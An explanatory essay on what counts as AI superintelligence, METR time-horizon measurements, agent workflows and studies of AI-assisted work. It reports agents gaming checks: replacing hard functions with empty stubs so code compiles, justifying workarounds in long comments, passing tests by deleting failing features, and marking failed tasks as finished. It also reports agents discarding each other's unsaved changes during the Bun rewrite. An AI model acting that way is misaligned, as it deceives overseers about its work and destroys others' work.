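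The main case against reading too much into the result comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that Claude couldn't have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. He also points out that the work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people or more had built over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which amazed people but led to little outside chess.

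Parts of Marcus's case are weak. He took the joke about 250,000 pages seriously, and he wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, whereas the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas". His comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and does office work. His point about verification is much stronger, because no program can check whether a business strategy or a biography is correct.

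Yudkowsky and Marcus therefore agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect AI to do best where people can test the result, but they disagree about how much important work can be tested this way. Many tasks fall somewhere between easy and impossible to test. A simulation can test a chip design in hours, but a new teaching method may take years to assess. AI research involves both quick and slow tests. A researcher can quickly measure whether a small model predicts text better, but finding out whether the same idea works at full scale takes a long and expensive training run.

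Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, makes a similar distinction in mathematics between solving open problems and building theory, which includes finding concepts that other people can use. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, discusses a lecture Tao gave in July 2026 and says there was no evidence then that OpenAI's Astra could build theory. Claude's part in the Riemann proof may be a first sign of that ability, but mathematicians will have to understand the theta-lift argument before they can tell whether it is.

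### One model, two scores

The second hard case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

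The difference comes from the harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses this score for comparisons with other models. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what goes into the context window.

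The right score depends on what counts as "the AI". People can use a notebook when they solve problems, so it seems fair to give a model the equivalent. If OpenAI's features help with unfamiliar work in general, they are part of the system and the higher score is reasonable, but if they suit these games in particular, the lower score better indicates how the model would do elsewhere. Even 99.9% wouldn't show superintelligence, since humans can solve every game. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

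### Jagged capability and learning on the job

Current models are still bad at learning from past work, which people do easily. A new employee who hears on Monday that a customer hates phone calls will normally remember it on Tuesday. A model can use this fact in its next job only if a program stores it in a note and retrieves it. Notes work well for single facts but less well for skills that are hard to write down, such as sensing which customers are about to leave. In August 2026 Nick Bostrom compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

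This weakness matters for the definition because most jobs involve months of such learning. A model could beat every professional in a one-day test and still be less useful than an average employee after a year. A newer model also isn't always an improvement in practice. In *AI #197* (thezvi, early December), Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". He still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, which came out two months earlier. This is one user's judgement, but benchmark scores could easily miss such a problem.

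Average scores are misleading when an AI's capability is jagged, meaning much stronger at some tasks than at others. An AI might do twice as well as the best human at 90 tasks out of 100 and half as well at the other ten. Its average would be far above the human's, but it would fail any definition that requires it to win at virtually all tasks. If a job needs one of those ten skills at every stage, the AI may not be able to do the job at all.

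### Physical and social skills

Definitions that count only cognitive tasks leave out much of what people do. Walking across a cluttered room has long been harder for robots than playing chess has been for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that human movement feels effortless because evolution had a very long time to refine it. In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. An AI that proves theorems but has no body would fail, although it might design a robot that passes.

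Whether this failure matters depends on why someone wants to know if an AI is superintelligent. Someone worried about AI taking over research can ignore coffee-making but not laboratory work, which is partly physical. If the question is whether AI could replace all human labour, no physical skill can be left out.

Social skills are harder to classify. Negotiating and teaching happen largely through language, so they probably count as cognitive, and a model can attempt them. But part of their value may come from the person who does them. A patient may want comfort from someone who has also been ill, and a business partner may want to negotiate with someone who would lose money if the deal failed. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* calls the whole comparison a "category error", because human intelligence emerges from cooperation and shared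 meaning. This is a good reason to compare AI with groups as well as individuals, but the comparison is still possible, since people can ask whether a research institute or an AI finds a cure first.

### Companies, and people who use AI

If groups are the right comparison, a large company might already seem superintelligent. A pharmaceutical firm with 50,000 employees can develop a vaccine, test it on three continents and produce a billion doses, none of which an individual could do alone. But on tasks that don't divide into parts, such as writing a sonnet, the company is only as good as its best employee. So it is superhuman at many tasks but not at virtually all of them.

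In the second thought experiment, the humans can use AI. Suppose an AI scores 70 on some task, an expert scores 60 and the two together score 85. The AI beats the unaided expert but loses to the pair. If a better version scores 90, the expert can use it too, and the pair may reach 95. Under this rule, the AI wins only when the human adds nothing or lowers the score. Chess has more or less reached that point. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, strong players working with computers could beat computers playing alone, but today's programs rarely benefit from human advice.

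AI hadn't clearly reached superintelligence in research mathematics by late 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the Riemann proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. On that view, Claude is superhuman only when it works with people. The Google DeepMind definition compares AI with humans who have only the technology of 2010, so the standard doesn't rise as people's tools improve. An AI could therefore qualify as ASI even if people still improved its work.

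### Is general intelligence the wrong target?

Some critics think the idea of surpassing humans "in all ways" is a mistake. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless" at others that any child can do. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument earlier on his website, The Technium, comparing the ladder of intelligence to the outdated picture of evolution as a ladder from fish up to humans.

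Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose a different target in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans aren't general either, and that people think they are only because they can't see their own blind spots. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays far worse than ordinary computers, and conclude that humans are bad at chess.

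Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They argue that, with limited energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them than one that attempts everything. They would therefore aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do tasks that humans can't. Progress would then mean learning new tasks faster.

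The best reply is that ASI requires neither a single scale of intelligence nor skill at every possible problem. It is enough for the AI to outperform humans on virtually every task in a long list of tasks that people care about. Each task can be compared separately, so the tasks don't need a common scale. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all conceivable problems, most of which are meaningless noise, while the tasks on the list have a lot of structure in common. The AI could also be a collection of specialists, as long as they worked together as one system.

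An AI that fully met Goldfeder and colleagues' standard would, once it had learned the tasks, also meet most definitions of ASI. Their proposal is more useful as a measure of progress, because it would heavily penalize a model that retains nothing it learned from earlier jobs.

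## What an AI agent does and what working around the clock adds

AI agents already do a good deal of paid work, especially programming, though their abilities are uneven. Companies can run many of them at once and all night, but the useful output depends on how often the agents succeed and how long people take to check their work.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company's invoices show the wrong date for customers in Sydney, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the problem. The harness sends the model this goal and a list of tools, including tools for searching files, editing them and running programs. The model first writes a plan to find the code that handles dates, correct it and run the company's tests.

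To search or open a file, the model writes a tool call, a command in a fixed format that the harness can carry out. The harness adds the result, known as an observation, to the context window and runs the model again on the longer text. Here the search finds three files. The model opens one, and the code in it records every sale in London time. At eight in the morning in Sydney it is the previous evening in London, so the invoice shows yesterday's date.

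The model changes the code to use Sydney time and runs the tests. Two fail because the accounting software expects London time. The harness adds the error messages to the context, and the model writes a better fix. The new code keeps London time in the records and converts it to Sydney time only when the company prints an invoice.

The model also saves a note for later agents that all stored times are in London time. Notes also help within a single long job, because the context window eventually fills up and the harness has to replace older text with a summary.

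The loop needs a stopping rule. The harness might stop it when all the tests pass, when the model marks the task as finished, or when the run reaches a limit on time or money. Passing tests is usually the best signal, because a model can easily mark a task as finished when it has failed.

Long runs use a lot of computation because the model works from the whole context at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context holds 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model has read about 10 million in total. Providers store the results of earlier processing and charge less for text the model has already read, which makes long runs affordable.

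### Many agents at once

One agent can direct others. A lead agent splits the goal into parts and writes instructions for each subagent. Each subagent runs its own loop with its own context and sends back a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to hold every detail in its context. This works well when the parts are independent, as when checking 500 files for the same mistake, but badly when two agents edit the same file or when one needs a decision that another hasn't made yet.

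Agents can also review each other's work. A reviewer with a separate context doesn't see the reasoning behind the first agent's answer, so it is less likely to accept mistakes in that reasoning. Two copies of the same model may still overlook the same error.

### The time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. Philanthropists provide most of its funding, and the big AI companies give it computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

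METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in 20 minutes. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of success is

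p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons from METR's chart:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
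| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at only about 4 hours.

A curve with h = 16 hours and b = 1 fits both figures. On that curve, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be hard to measure because even a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Still, the calculation shows why a model that often completes a two-day task may not be safe to leave unsupervised on a one-hour task if failure would have serious consequences.

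### How fast the horizon grows

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2024, but the exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) reported that revising its set of tasks in January 2026 cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That raised the estimated growth from about ten times a year to about 17 times. The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

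The top of the chart is especially uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough that the best models failed at them. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even the larger set of tasks was nearly saturated.

Equal ratios on the chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the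 2-to-30-minute range, so the chart probably exaggerates it. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was outside that range.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

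### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon might not apply to office work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

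Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace many workers. He points out that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, that none involve working with other agents, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. These are good reasons to distrust a claim such as "AI can now do 12 hours of a programmer's work", but weaker reasons to doubt that models have improved, because METR gives old and new models the same tasks.

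Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents. He concludes that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

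Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect experts' times, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. The remaining gap would still be large, most likely because the work is messier. Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, but the companies' records are short and their methods have changed.

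Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models of late 2026 can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate shouldn't be read as a prediction about an ordinary working week.

### How errors build up

Longer tasks are harder partly because there are more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes and the agent repairs them, the rate of lasting mistakes falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises to 61%.

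The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that would be roughly 5 hours, not far from the 4 hours Naam gives for Mythos Preview.

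Real mistakes don't follow such a simple pattern. Some are harmless, and agents notice many others themselves. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely. If an agent writes in its notes that all times are in Sydney time when they are in London time, it will start with the wrong time zone in every later session where it reads the note. A summary made when the context is full can also leave out the detail that would have exposed the error.

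Automatic tests help because they don't depend on what the agent believes. When one fails, the agent learns of a mistake soon after making it, before other work depends on it. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* calls such a check a "test oracle" and argues that the most important question for any month-long task is whether it has one. The reviewer expects models with an oracle to succeed half the time on such tasks within five years, perhaps without being much larger.

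However, tests catch only the problems they check for. METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half. An agent that aims to pass the tests can also do so without doing the job, for example by deleting the feature that fails.

### Hours, speed and copies

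An agent can produce more than a person for three reasons. It can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which is 4.2 times as many. It may get more done in each hour. And its owner can run several copies. These factors multiply, so ten agents working day and night at human speed would do 42 times as much as one person.

The total is misleading if a person has to check the results. In an invented example, a person takes 4 hours per task and finishes 10 tasks in a 40-hour week. Agents then take over the tasks, working at the same speed, and the person only reviews their work. Checking a result takes 15 minutes, and repairing a failed one takes another hour.

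If the agents succeed 80% of the time, the reviewer spends an average of 27 minutes on each task (15 minutes plus a fifth of an hour). In 40 hours, the reviewer clears about 89 tasks, which is 8.9 times one person's output. At a success rate of 50%, the average rises to 45 minutes, and the reviewer clears about 53 tasks, or 5.3 times one person's output.

Two agents are almost enough to keep the reviewer busy. Working day and night, each finishes 42 tasks a week, and at 80% success the 84 results take 37.8 hours to check and repair. A third agent would add 42 more results, but the reviewer would have time for only about five of them. Even with ten agents, the reviewer's limited time would keep output at 8.9 times one person's instead of 42 times.

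Even if the agents never failed, a reviewer who checked everything could get through at most 160 tasks, or 16 times one person's output. Automatic tests that cut each check from 15 minutes to 3 would also allow 160 tasks, with agents that failed a fifth of the time. If the reviewer had to redo every failed task from scratch, which takes 4 hours, output would fall to 3.8 times one person's at 80% success and 1.8 times at 50%.

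Extra hours and extra copies can also replace each other. Nine agents that worked only in office hours would finish 90 tasks a week, slightly more than two agents working around the clock. So if copies are cheap, night work adds little to the output of a company with many separate tasks. It matters much more for a job whose steps must be done in order. If the job takes 120 hours, a person would need three weeks, but an agent working at the same speed could finish it in five days. The agent would lose much of that advantage if it got stuck at seven on a Friday evening and nobody checked on it until nine on Monday morning, 62 hours later.

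Giving an agent more time or money on the same problem often brings diminishing returns too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to improve an already fast entry. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that fail. The models were cheaper than people only on budgets below a break-even point of at most $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and these models are older than the best ones of November 2026, but the experiment suggests that not every hour an agent runs should be counted as an hour of progress.

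### A C compiler in two weeks

To test how much agents could build with little supervision, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) reports that the work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust and could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

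No agent was in charge. Whenever an agent finished a session, a script started a new one, which read the notes and picked the next problem. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. Carlini mostly left the agents alone and spent his effort on the tests and the agents' environment. For example, he made the tests print only a few lines so that their output wouldn't fill the context, and he added an option to run only a small sample of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

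The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. The earlier tests had been hundreds of separate small jobs, but compiling the kernel was one big job. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so adding more agents no longer helped. Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people had built over decades. His script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

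The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites, but it had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these faults but didn't fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. More hours might not have helped, because the project seemed close to the limit of what the model could do.

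### Bun's move to Rust

Three months later, agents completed a larger job on Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs that is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did this in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent, but he published the record of changes.

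Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude saved the rules in a file for the other agents. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

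The agents worked through the night, saving 602 sets of changes between one and three in the morning on 6 May. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Within minutes of the full start, agents were disrupting each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

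The translation could be checked because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in neither Zig nor Rust. After the translation, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version, which added about a million lines of code, only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

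The tests still missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the move and broke after it, and says his team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from the finished product, so the program worked in the version for developers but failed in the version for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code, its programming agent, since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

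The agents' work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 5,800 working hours in total. By that estimate, the agents cost about $29 for each hour of human work they replaced, not counting Sumner's own time. His estimate may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by people often take twice as long as planned, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one also needs.

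These numbers roughly show where the gain came from. If 64 agents had run constantly for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours, nearly three times the human estimate. Each agent would then have done about a third as much per hour as an engineer, partly because most of the agents were checking or correcting code and partly because a slow disk sometimes held them all up. The job went about 90 times faster than it would have with one engineer, which is 4.2 for longer hours, multiplied by 64 for the number of agents and by one third for the work each did per hour. Fewer than 64 agents were probably running for much of the time, in which case each did more per hour and the number of agents contributed less. Either way, the number of agents mattered far more than their longer hours, and Sumner could use so many only because the tests did most of the checking.

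## What studies of AI-assisted work have found

The estimated speed-up in Bun's move to Rust depends on Sumner's guess of how long people would have needed. Researchers can replace such guesses with measurements, most reliably by choosing at random which tasks people do with AI, so that those tasks are no easier on average than the others.

### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished in about 56% less time than programmers without it. But the task was short and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

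In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested AI on real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models of early 2025.

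Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

Screen recordings partly explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The projects were also hard for AI to help with because they averaged over a million lines of code and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down.

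It is less clear why the developers misjudged their own speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster.

The slowdown could be much smaller than 19%, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so they may have spent some of the extra time on larger changes, though Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence for this. The models are so old that the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still the best evidence that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

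### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. Over more than 800 tasks, AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

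In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up, METR measures only the other five and finds no gain.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. If a developer gives instructions for 10 minutes, works on something else for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then accepts the result, the task took an hour by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's time. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

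METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The refusals show that developers valued AI highly, but they aren't good evidence that it made them faster, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time.

### Experiments outside software

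Job interviewing is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have randomly replaced people with an AI agent on a large scale. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

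AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. These outcomes are more useful than a count of completed interviews, because an agent could hold more interviews and find worse candidates. But the interviews followed a set structure, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents do work in which they have to decide what to do next.

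An experiment with management consultants had more mixed results. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and they published the final paper in 2026. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed about 12% more work, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a task that the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, a loss that would not have shown up if the researchers had measured only time.

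Evidence on newer agents outside software is often weaker because it comes from surveys. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March. While 81% had tried chatbots for research, only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Those who used agents posted more working papers. However, researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and the most productive people may have adopted them first. A count of papers also doesn't show whether the research got better.

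### A company that tried to double its output

The best long-term evidence on programmers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the work of 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit its staff's use of AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code.

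The average developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This raw comparison doesn't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be 1.5 divided by 1.2, or a gain of 25%.

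With this method, the estimate for April 2026 falls from 2.09 times to 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. Most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more, so a test that lasted a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The same approach gives an average gain of about 22% over all the months after adoption, while two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate the gain because they treat the company's surge in early 2026 as a general trend. There is good evidence that AI helped, but the exact size of the gain is unclear.

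The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so staff don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose faster than new features, but He and colleagues had no records of where the bugs came from, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had caused.

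Pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company shifted much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But some faults, such as code that nobody on the team understands, take years to cause trouble.

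Open-source projects have a similar problem. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 67.5% of the pull requests that humans write with AI come from people who don't own the code they are changing, and project members close most such requests without an explicit review. A merged pull request therefore doesn't prove that someone checked the work.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, which became its main agent, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. That is still cheap if each pull request saves an hour of an engineer's time, but counting pull requests doesn't measure time saved.

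### From lines of code to finished software

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more software for people to use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately.

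They separated three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 36%. Agents that work alongside the developer added 109%, and agents that take a task and work on it alone added another 34%. Together these make up the widely reported increase of about 180%. The effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product:

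| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of the software for people to use. The most likely reason for the small increase in releases is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. But a release can contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases wouldn't show.

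The figures for commits and releases cover slightly different tools. Demirer and colleagues gave no release estimate for agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish a release themselves. In a fair comparison that excludes them, commits still rose far more than releases, by about 145% against 30%.

The averages also give every developer equal weight. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with one person who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but the total rises only from 101 to 112, or 11%. In their data, agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The total amount of code therefore probably rose by well under 180%.

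People may also adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features. Their activity jumped, then returned to roughly its earlier level, while the gains from AI lasted for at least 30 weeks.

The gains also seem to depend on the model. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the effect levelled off for several months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Practice alone probably would not cause such a sudden rise. These estimates come mostly from 2025, so they may be too low for the agents of late 2026.

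### What workers say they gain

Workers often estimate larger gains than researchers measure. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable (VibecodedThis, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*). Demirer told MIT Sloan that he hears of developers doing in minutes what used to take a day.

Both reports could be accurate even if total output has grown much less. A task that shrinks from a day to ten minutes may be one of many in a week. People may also count useful extras that they wouldn't have made without AI, such as a chart for a meeting. These add some value but save no time. Still, the first METR trial is a strong reason not to accept such estimates without a measurement.

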